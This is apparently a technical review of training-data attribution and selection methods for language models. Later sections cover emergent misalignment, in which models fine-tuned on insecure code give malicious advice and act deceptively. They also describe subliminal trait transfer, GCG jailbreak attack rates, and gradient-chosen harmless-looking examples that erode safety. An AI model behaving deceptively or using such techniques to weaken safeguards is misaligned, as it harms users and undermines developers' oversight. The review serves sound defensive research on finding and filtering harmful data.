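Ivison and colleagues found a 12-point gap between RDS+ and LESS on Codex in single runs. Here the gap is only about 3 points, and random selection does at least as well as either method. Across all four models, with 5,000 or 10,000 examples, RDS+ scored higher than LESS in 21 of 40 comparisons. LESS scored higher in every comparison on TyDiQA, while RDS+ scored higher in seven of eight on Codex and six of eight on GSM8K. Many of the other differences are too small to mean much.

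#### Why a lower query loss may not raise the test score

Query loss covers every token of a reference solution, while a mathematics benchmark checks only the final answer and a programming benchmark checks only whether the code works. Suppose a solution has 90 tokens of wording and 10 of numbers, and fine-tuning lowers the average loss on the wording from 0.5 to 0.3 but raises it on the numbers from 1.0 to 1.2. The overall loss falls from 0.55 to 0.39, even though the model has become worse at arithmetic.

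The queries may also represent the task badly. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on the test loss that includes both the distance from the selected data to the queries and the distance from the queries to the test problems. Better selection can reduce only the first distance. The proof assumes a bounded loss, but the usual loss for language models is unbounded, so the bound is more useful for understanding the problem than for predicting results.

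Length is another possible reason. LESS selected shorter texts than RDS+ and GTR on all five tasks, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer texts helped the similarity methods at larger sizes. The longest solutions did well in *DeGMatch*, which supports this for long reasoning. But in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which cut texts at 2,048 tokens, training on the longest examples gave a worse average than training on random ones (74.2 compared with 82.6).

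#### Different examples, similar updates

LESS and LESSER choose mostly different examples. When each selected 5,000 examples for Llama 2, the two sets had between 214 and 505 examples in common, depending on the task, compared with about 127 expected for two random selections. This is consistent with the moderate correlation between output-layer and full-gradient rankings of individual examples.

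Zhang and colleagues explain the similar results by comparing the gradients of batches of 128 examples, the size used in each training step. Even random batches have very similar gradients, with a median cosine of 0.81, so they first subtracted the average gradient of random batches. After that, the median cosine with LESS batches was 0.29 for LESSER batches, 0.03 for RDS+ batches, and 0.53 for other batches from the same LESS selection.

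Averaging gradients can reveal agreement that is almost invisible between single examples. If all the gradients in two batches of 128 examples have the same length and every pair of them has a cosine of 0.01, the two batch averages have a cosine of about 0.56. A score that is too inaccurate to identify individual influential documents can therefore still select useful training data. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that attribution may need a closer approximation to the full gradient than selection does.

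They found closer agreement in reinforcement learning, where a model samples several answers to each problem and learns from rewards for them. In one test, they replaced the rewards for half of 512 problems with coin flips and had each method choose 128 problems. LESSER chose 38 of the corrupted problems and full gradients chose 35, while random selection would choose 64 on average. A rule that ignores the queries and prefers problems the model seems to solve about half the time chose 111, because random rewards make a problem look as if the model solves it about half the time.

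### Answer format and gradient similarity

Xia and colleagues argued that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the reasoning a task needs. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested this claim by varying the answer format and the task separately. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven formats: two kinds of yes-or-no judgement, four kinds of multiple choice, and JSON. They took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets.

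Researchers averaged the gradient cosines between examples from two datasets and corrected for how much the examples vary within each dataset. For instance, an average cosine of 0.02 between two datasets becomes 0.4 if the average within each dataset is 0.05. Different benchmarks in the same format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. Versions of the same benchmark in different classes of format, such as multiple choice and JSON, had a corrected cosine of about zero. The pattern held throughout pretraining and for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

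Kim and colleagues found a similar bias in the examples that LESS selected for Xia and colleagues' experiments. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, as in the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TyDiQA.

The controlled experiment probably exaggerates how much format matters in ordinary instruction data. If the answer to a mathematics problem is only "B", the loss on that answer involves very little mathematics. None of the seven formats was a long free-form response, where the content of the task accounts for more of the loss. Kim and colleagues left out the gradients of the output layer and word embeddings to keep shared answer words from driving the similarity. This doesn't fully remove the effect of vocabulary, because the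 error signal reaching the lower layers still depends on the answer token.

Matching the format of the target task can also have a real influence. If a model often fails to answer with a letter, training it on letter answers lowers its loss on multiple-choice questions and raises its score, whatever the subject. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and criticize how gradient similarity is interpreted, not the gains from LESS. Still, a gradient ranking full of multiple-choice history questions may not show where a model learned chemistry. The experiment tested only gradients, so it doesn't show whether hidden-state similarity responds more to content.

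### Directions that most examples share

When candidates all have the same general form, their gradients may be too similar to compare usefully. Lee and colleagues studied this with long mathematical solutions. For five mathematics targets, the 50 directions in which the candidates' gradients varied most accounted for 87% to 89% of the total variance. Rankings based on those directions were much the same whichever target supplied the queries.

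If a query has gradient (10, 1) and two candidates have gradients (10, −1) and (5, 1), their cosines with the query are 0.98 and 0.995, so the candidates seem almost equally good. Without the large first coordinate, the cosines are −1 and 1.

DeGMatch removes such directions before comparing gradients.

1. Use an external text encoder to keep the candidates whose problem statements are most similar to the queries, three times as many as the final selection needs.
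2. Compute and compress the gradients of these candidates and the queries.
3. Subtract the candidates' average gradient from all of them.
4. Remove the directions along which the candidates vary most.
5. Score each candidate by its average cosine with the closest query gradients, multiplied by the length of its gradient within the space that the query gradients span.

The inverse Hessian in an influence function shrinks such directions instead of deleting them. To check that the removal made rankings more specific, Lee and colleagues tried to identify which of the five targets had produced each ranking. They succeeded 56% of the time using only the 50 dominant directions and 71% after removing those directions and the average, compared with 20% for guessing.

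They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 solutions selected by each method and averaged its scores over eight mathematics benchmarks. The average was 60.7 with DeGMatch, 58.2 with RDS+ and 57.0 with LESS. Training on all 93,000 solutions gave 58.8, but the training set-up was different. The DeGMatch and RDS+ selections contained similar numbers of tokens, so length is unlikely to explain the gap between them. DeGMatch differs from LESS in several ways, including its use of an embedding filter, so their scores alone don't show how much removing the common directions helped.

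Hidden states have a similar problem. Shu and colleagues replaced every number in the pool's vectors with its sign, and GSM8K accuracy after selection hardly changed (87.72%, compared with 87.64% for the original vectors). They take this to mean that the vectors contain a lot of redundant information. This is fairly weak evidence, because when vectors have thousands of entries, the signs alone can preserve the angle between two of them quite well, even without redundancy.

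Their remedy, whitening, subtracts the average vector and rescales the rest so that every direction has the same variance. If $\bar h$ is the average hidden-state vector and $C$ is the covariance matrix, the dot product of two whitened vectors is

$$(h_i - \bar h)^\top C^{-1} (h_j - \bar h)$$

Apart from the subtracted average, the similarity between whitened hidden states is the hidden-state factor in the curvature-corrected influence formula for the output layer. It therefore captures part of an influence function without any gradients, but omits the agreement between residuals. Shu and colleagues also drop some of the whitened dimensions and compare the vectors by cosine similarity.

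Shu and colleagues selected 70,000 examples from a pool of 2 million and fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter model on them. Over four benchmarks and five runs, whitened vectors averaged 83.96, compared with 82.60 for RDS+, 82.58 for random selection and 83.25 for the full pool. RDS+ was no better than random selection, in contrast to Ivison and colleagues' results. As Shu and colleagues describe the method, the queries are the benchmark's own test examples, which should have made selection by similarity easier than it would be in practice. Running the whitened vectors through Nayak and colleagues' ten-part test would show whether they also predict query loss or whether predicting it requires the residuals.

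## Behaviour learned from training data that does not resemble it

Choosing training data by similarity works when useful examples resemble the target task. Explaining a behaviour is harder, because a model can also learn it from examples that look nothing like it. A similarity ranking would then miss the examples that caused the behaviour, and you couldn't tell from the ranking that they were missing.

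Grosse and colleagues gave early evidence of this in 2023. By their estimates, the most influential passages for larger models tended to share themes, not words, with the query, as in the shutdown example. They also studied how passages in one language affect the model's responses in another. BM25 would miss most of these passages because they share few words with the query, though a multilingual text encoder might place the two close together.

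Word matching can also overrate passages that have little influence. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage's influence fell to nearly zero when it contained the query's key phrases in the opposite order. BM25 ignores word order, so it would give both versions of the passage the same score.

They also found that a few passages had far more influence than the rest, but that the total influence was spread over many passages. Their estimates describe pretrained models, even when a fine-tuned assistant wrote the response, and they did not check these patterns by retraining.

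### Indirect evidence for grammar

Language models learn some grammatical patterns that are rare or absent in their training text, so they must learn them partly from sentences that don't contain them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026) tries to identify those sentences and tests the result by retraining.

Its queries are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct, while the version ending in "herself" is not. If $m$ is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, the query loss is

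$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The gradient of this loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$. Like the residual, this weight shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the right answer, from 0.5 when the model has no preference to about 0.02 when $m$ is 4.

The researchers defined indirect evidence as follows.

1. They trained a model with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia.
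2. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they averaged the query loss over several hundred pairs.
3. They scored every training sentence with EK-FAC, normalised as in RelatIF.
4. They used hand-written rules to exclude direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the pattern itself.
5. They took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.

They then removed these sentences and retrained from the same starting parameters, with the rest of the data in the same order. They repeated the whole procedure for five sets of starting parameters. The table gives accuracy for five of the patterns, on pairs that they had not used as queries. Guessing would score 50%.

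| Pattern | All data | Random group removed | BM25 group removed | Indirect evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this sketch", not "this sketches" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Passive verbs | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| "only" with words like "ever" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| "themselves" after a relative clause | 59.1 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

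For every pattern and every starting point, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest usually made little difference.

Shared structure explains the influence of the indirect evidence better than shared words do. The indirect evidence's average BM25 score, which measures word overlap, was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random sentences and about half that of the BM25 group. For the 11 patterns where the researchers could count how many of a rule's structural conditions each sentence met, the indirect evidence met them at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. For example, one influential sentence for the "themselves" pattern, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has a reflexive pronoun that agrees with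 its subject but no relative clause.

Finding every sentence that contains a pattern might not be enough to explain how a model learned it. In one test of subject-verb agreement, removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, about 87% of the total, lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 69.1%. Removing the same number of sentences of indirect evidence lowered it to 64.2%.

Some of the largest effects are hard to interpret. A model that had only forgotten a pattern should score about 50%, but the model in the last row scored 6.3%, so it nearly always favoured the wrong sentence. The removal may have changed its preference for certain sentence templates more than its grammatical ability. The researchers acknowledge this possibility for patterns that their models had barely learned. Some of the "indirect" evidence is also quite direct. The rule for the first row covers only a fixed list of nouns that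 does not include "products", so "those products" counts as indirect.

BM25's query was also difficult because it pooled all the words from hundreds of sentence pairs. The experiment did not include embedding similarity, which uses hidden states and might capture some of the structure that word matching misses.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code when nobody had asked for it. The models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code with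 a harmless educational purpose.

Suppose the query is a response that recommends violence. It would share almost no words with a Python function, so BM25 would give the pair a low score, and an external embedding would probably place the two far apart. Both methods would rank a harmless news report about violence above the insecure code. They would also have trouble distinguishing the insecure code from the educational examples, where the code can be just as insecure but the request gives a good reason for it.

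Training loss might be somewhat higher on insecure code than on secure code if the model assigns higher probability to secure code. But the loss can't connect the code to the violent advice, because it doesn't depend on the query. Hidden-state similarity might do better if the model's representations of insecure code and malicious advice share something like a feature for bad intent.

Subliminal learning is even harder to trace. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an example using favourite colours. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "My favorite color is emerald" and writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite colour, the student often gives emerald, or a related colour, a higher probability than it did before training.

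BM25 and external embeddings cannot link the numbers to the teacher's colour preference, because the numbers contain no words about colours. A person or a language model reading them would have the same problem. Training loss would mostly reflect how unpredictable the numbers are, and the preference would probably account for only a tiny part of it. Gradients and hidden states could contain a trace of the preference, since they depend on how the model processes the numbers.

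*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested EK-FAC and two versions of gradient cosine on three models. These methods identified the responsible data in some settings, but not reliably. The comparison method looked for "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Finding these requires access to other versions of the teacher, which someone with only the training data wouldn't have.

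Every method worked less well when filtering out whole examples than with finer filtering, though EK-FAC often gave a stronger signal than divergence tokens for whole examples. If only a few tokens in each sequence carry the trait, a score for the whole sequence mixes them with many irrelevant ones.

### Searching for a trait instead of a text

One response is a poor description of a trait such as malice, because it also has a topic, a length and particular words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the response with a concept vector $v$, a direction in the model's hidden states that corresponds to the trait. If $a(x_i)$ is the hidden state at one layer for a query $x_i$, their score is

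$$\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x_i)\big)^\top H^{-1} g_j$$

This estimates how training on example $j$ affects the strength of the concept rather than the loss on a particular response. It takes about as much computation as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues then derive two scores that take less.

1. They leave out the inverse Hessian.
2. They ignore how a change to the parameters affects the query and the training example differently. This leaves $v \cdot \nabla_a L_j$, the agreement between the concept and the gradient with respect to the training example's hidden state.
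3. They replace this gradient with the difference between two hidden states, one for the training response $y_j$ and one for the response $y'_j$ that the model would write itself. The result is called Projection Difference:

$$v \cdot \big(a(x_j, y_j) - a(x_j, y'_j)\big)$$

4. They leave out the model's own response, which gives the Vector Filter, $v \cdot a(x_j, y_j)$.

The second and third steps are loose approximations, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the final scores predict influence, but it does show what each score leaves out. Projection Difference keeps a rough counterpart of the residual, because it measures how the training response differs from what the model already does. Suppose one training response has a concept strength of 3.0 where the model's own response would have 2.8, and another has 1.5 where the model's own would have 0.2. The Vector Filter ranks the first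 higher. Projection Difference scores them 0.2 and 1.3, so it ranks the second higher, as training on that response would change the model more.

Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on Qwen2.5-7B with four fine-tuning datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by each score, retrained the model without the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, and had a language model rate how "evil" the new model's responses were.

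Concept Influence worked better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. The two simpler scores, the Vector Filter and Projection Difference, also beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test conversations. On the mathematics mistakes, the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than influence functions. These two scores therefore share some of the weakness of ordinary similarity, because they work best when the harmful data resemble the behaviour.

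Small subsets of the training data could have a large effect. Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1% after training on the full insecure-code dataset and about 10% after training only on a subset with high influence scores.

The simpler scores were much faster. For 1,000 examples, the Vector Filter took 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142, while influence functions took 1,161, not counting the time to fit their curvature approximation. The simpler scores also don't require fine-tuning the model first, so developers can use them to screen data before training.

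Kowal and colleagues also tried the scores on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations that contains some toxic examples. Fine-tuning on all the English data raised a base model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from using less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of training data.

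### Probes, judges and changes in hidden states

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tested four ways of finding harmful data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's hidden states. To build one, Rosser and Lee had a language model write responses that strongly showed a behaviour and others that strongly lacked it. They fitted a logistic regression to separate the hidden states of the two groups, which gave a direction $\hat w$ of length 1. If $h(x)$ is a document's average hidden state and $\mu$ is the average over the training data, the document's score is

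$$\hat w \cdot (h(x) - \mu)$$

Unlike plain hidden-state similarity, this score uses a direction that comes from contrasting two groups of responses. If both groups cover the same topics, the topic should have little effect on the score.

Their language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each document from −5 to 5 on how much it might encourage the behaviour. They instructed the judge to ignore the topic and look for patterns in the response, such as accepting false assumptions.

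The activation score compares changes that fine-tuning caused. Let $h_0$ be the average hidden state before fine-tuning and $h_1$ the one after. For $K$ queries $q_k$ that bring out the behaviour, the average change is

$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_1(q_k) - h_0(q_k)\big)$$

and a training document's score is

$$\frac{v}{\|v\|} \cdot \big(h_1(x) - h_0(x)\big)$$

Unlike embedding similarity, this method scores documents by the direction in which fine-tuning moved their hidden states, so even documents about different subjects can get the same score. It needs both the original and the fine-tuned model, so it can't screen data before training. It also doesn't isolate the effect of one document, because the change in that document's hidden state comes from training on all the data.

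| Examples removed | Misaligned responses | Share of the harmful examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.72% | – |
| Random | 13.94% | 50.3% |
| Highest by EK-FAC | 12.15% | 70.8% |
| Highest by activation score | 6.14% | 67.6% |
| Highest by probe | 2.65% | 76.4% |
| Highest by language-model judge | 0% | 97.3% |
| All harmful examples, using the labels | 0% | 100% |

EK-FAC did little better than random removal, and the gap is only about one standard error because each rate comes from 800 responses. That is before counting variation between training runs. Filtering by activation score removed fewer harmful examples than EK-FAC but lowered misalignment more. The examples it removed may have been more damaging, or the difference may partly reflect chance.

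This test was easy for the judge because any reader can recognise risky financial advice. A judge would probably do much worse on the number sequences from subliminal learning. The judge also used the most compute of the methods, followed by EK-FAC, which took about two hours on eight H200 processors to score 25,000 documents in a later experiment. Probes used much less compute.

### Tracing a loss of safety with gradients

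Reddy and colleagues tested whether they could use gradients to trace misaligned behaviour back to the insecure code that causes it. They compared 6,000 insecure code examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones, using harmful responses from the misaligned models as queries. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compares compressed gradients from the last four layer blocks and leaves out curvature.

Insecure examples scored higher than secure ones with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model fine-tuned on insecure code, but only 0.604 for a Qwen model fine-tuned the same way. Before fine-tuning, the AUC was below chance for Mistral (0.431) and close to it for Qwen (0.552). Gradients from the original models would therefore have given little warning that the code was dangerous.

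The signal also depended on which responses served as queries. With gradients from the fine-tuned Qwen model and harmful responses from Mistral, the AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher than insecure code. A score that reliably tracked harm shouldn't reverse when the queries change. The tests also involved no retraining, so they measure only whether the gradients separate the two kinds of code.

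Reddy and colleagues did retrain models in a second experiment. They used SimpleLoRIF to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by their similarity to about 43,000 unsafe responses. The scoring took about an hour on eight H100 processors, using gradients from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples and trained three small models on the rest.

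They then attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. For Qwen, the attack succeeded 47.7% of the time after training on all the data, 47.3% after filtering with a language-model judge, and 37% after gradient filtering. The gradient filter also did better than random removal and an older gradient-based filter, and the results were similar for Llama and Olmo models.

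The comparison doesn't show that judges are generally worse than gradients. This judge rated how unsuitable a text was for general audiences, so it penalised mild profanity and financial advice without disclaimers, whereas Rosser and Lee's judge rated how much a document might encourage a behaviour. The gap between the methods also depended on how much data was removed. For the Llama model, the success rates with gradients and the judge were similar after removing 10% of the data (33.7% and 35.0%) but much further apart after removing 20% (30.3% and 39.0%).

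The gradient filter may also have responded to surface features, as gradient similarity responds to answer format. In a multilingual part of Tulu 3, it removed English examples at 1.73 times the average rate. Reddy and colleagues suggest this may be because the dataset is so clean. If the unsafe responses used as queries were mostly in English, shared language is a simpler explanation. The filter also removed 39% of a subset that includes refusals of harmful requests, which resemble unsafe responses in topic.

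Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier study in which He and colleagues used gradients to pick 100 harmless-looking fine-tuning examples. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on a model trained on those examples, compared with 13% on a model trained on 100 random ones. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions. So gradients can sometimes find a small set of examples that have a large effect, even though a person reading them would not suspect it.

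### When no filter works

Rosser and Lee also applied their four methods to ordinary behaviours of an AI assistant, and nearly all of them failed. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 that had finished "mid-training", a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data for OLMo's reasoning assistant.

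They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, the researchers removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared the result with random removal. Except on refusal, no method, including EK-FAC, reliably did better than random removal. Removing the examples that one probe ranked highest appeared to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also behaved like the mid-trained model on every other measure, so the fine-tuning had probably gone badly.

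Removing 2,500 documents, chosen by any of the methods, did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the documents, or roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The model also kept using bold text after Rosser and Lee deleted every pair of asterisks that marked it in the training data. That test didn't depend on attribution, since the asterisks are easy to find without it.

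They offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through weak signals spread over nearly all the data. Alternatively, the model may already have had them as part of an assistant persona from mid-training, and fine-tuning made it adopt that persona more consistently.

To test this, they fine-tuned the mid-trained model only on coding problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. The model used bold text and validated feelings less often than after full fine-tuning, and its refusals did not increase. Both explanations fit this result, because coding data could contain weak signals for many behaviours or could bring out the assistant persona.

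Other evidence favours the persona explanation. OLMo's mid-training data already included instructions and reasoning examples, some from a source also used for the fine-tuning data. Starting the mid-trained model's response with "Okay," moved all its behaviours except refusal towards those of the fine-tuned model. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo that had not been mid-trained, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, and coding data alone reproduced less of the behaviour.

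For refusal, however, probes and the judge found examples whose removal reduced the behaviour. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of those examples to the coding data, the refusals returned. Removing and then adding examples gives stronger evidence than removal alone, because a badly trained model might also refuse less often.

The fine-tuned model in this experiment gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo assistant. Models that showed less of a behaviour often gave fewer usable answers, which makes it hard to distinguish removing a trait from damaging the assistant. Full fine-tuning on all the data could give different results.

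### How much of this is the proxies' fault

In the grammar study, the proxy was clearly the problem, because gradient-based scores found sentences whose removal changed the model, while BM25 mostly did not. Any score that uses only the text also fails on subliminal learning, but switching to gradients doesn't reliably solve the problem.

The results on emergent misalignment are less clear because none of these removal experiments included plain embedding similarity. Probes and concept vectors use the same hidden states, but they are used to detect a trait rather than find similar text. Their success suggests that hidden states contain useful information that ordinary similarity may miss. It also suggests that a few sample responses can describe a broad behaviour poorly, whatever the score. This could partly explain the weak result for EK-FAC, which also depends on a set of queries.

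The failures on OLMo's broader behaviours point to a problem with ranking individual examples. Suppose a model adopts an assistant persona after training on any 1,000 of 25,000 examples. Removing any 6,250 leaves 18,750, which is still enough to produce the persona. Every example, and every group of 6,250, therefore has zero influence on the behaviour, and an accurate method would give all the examples the same score. Real estimates contain noise, so they still produce a top 10%, and that list looks no different from one that contains the real cause.

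If only 500 examples teach refusal, a good ranking can place nearly all of them in the top 10%, and removing them will have a large effect. Whether attribution by single examples can work therefore depends on how the model learned the behaviour. Researchers can test this before ranking the examples by training on an unrelated slice of the data, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems. If the behaviour still appears, a more accurate influence estimate is unlikely to help them find a small set of documents to delete.
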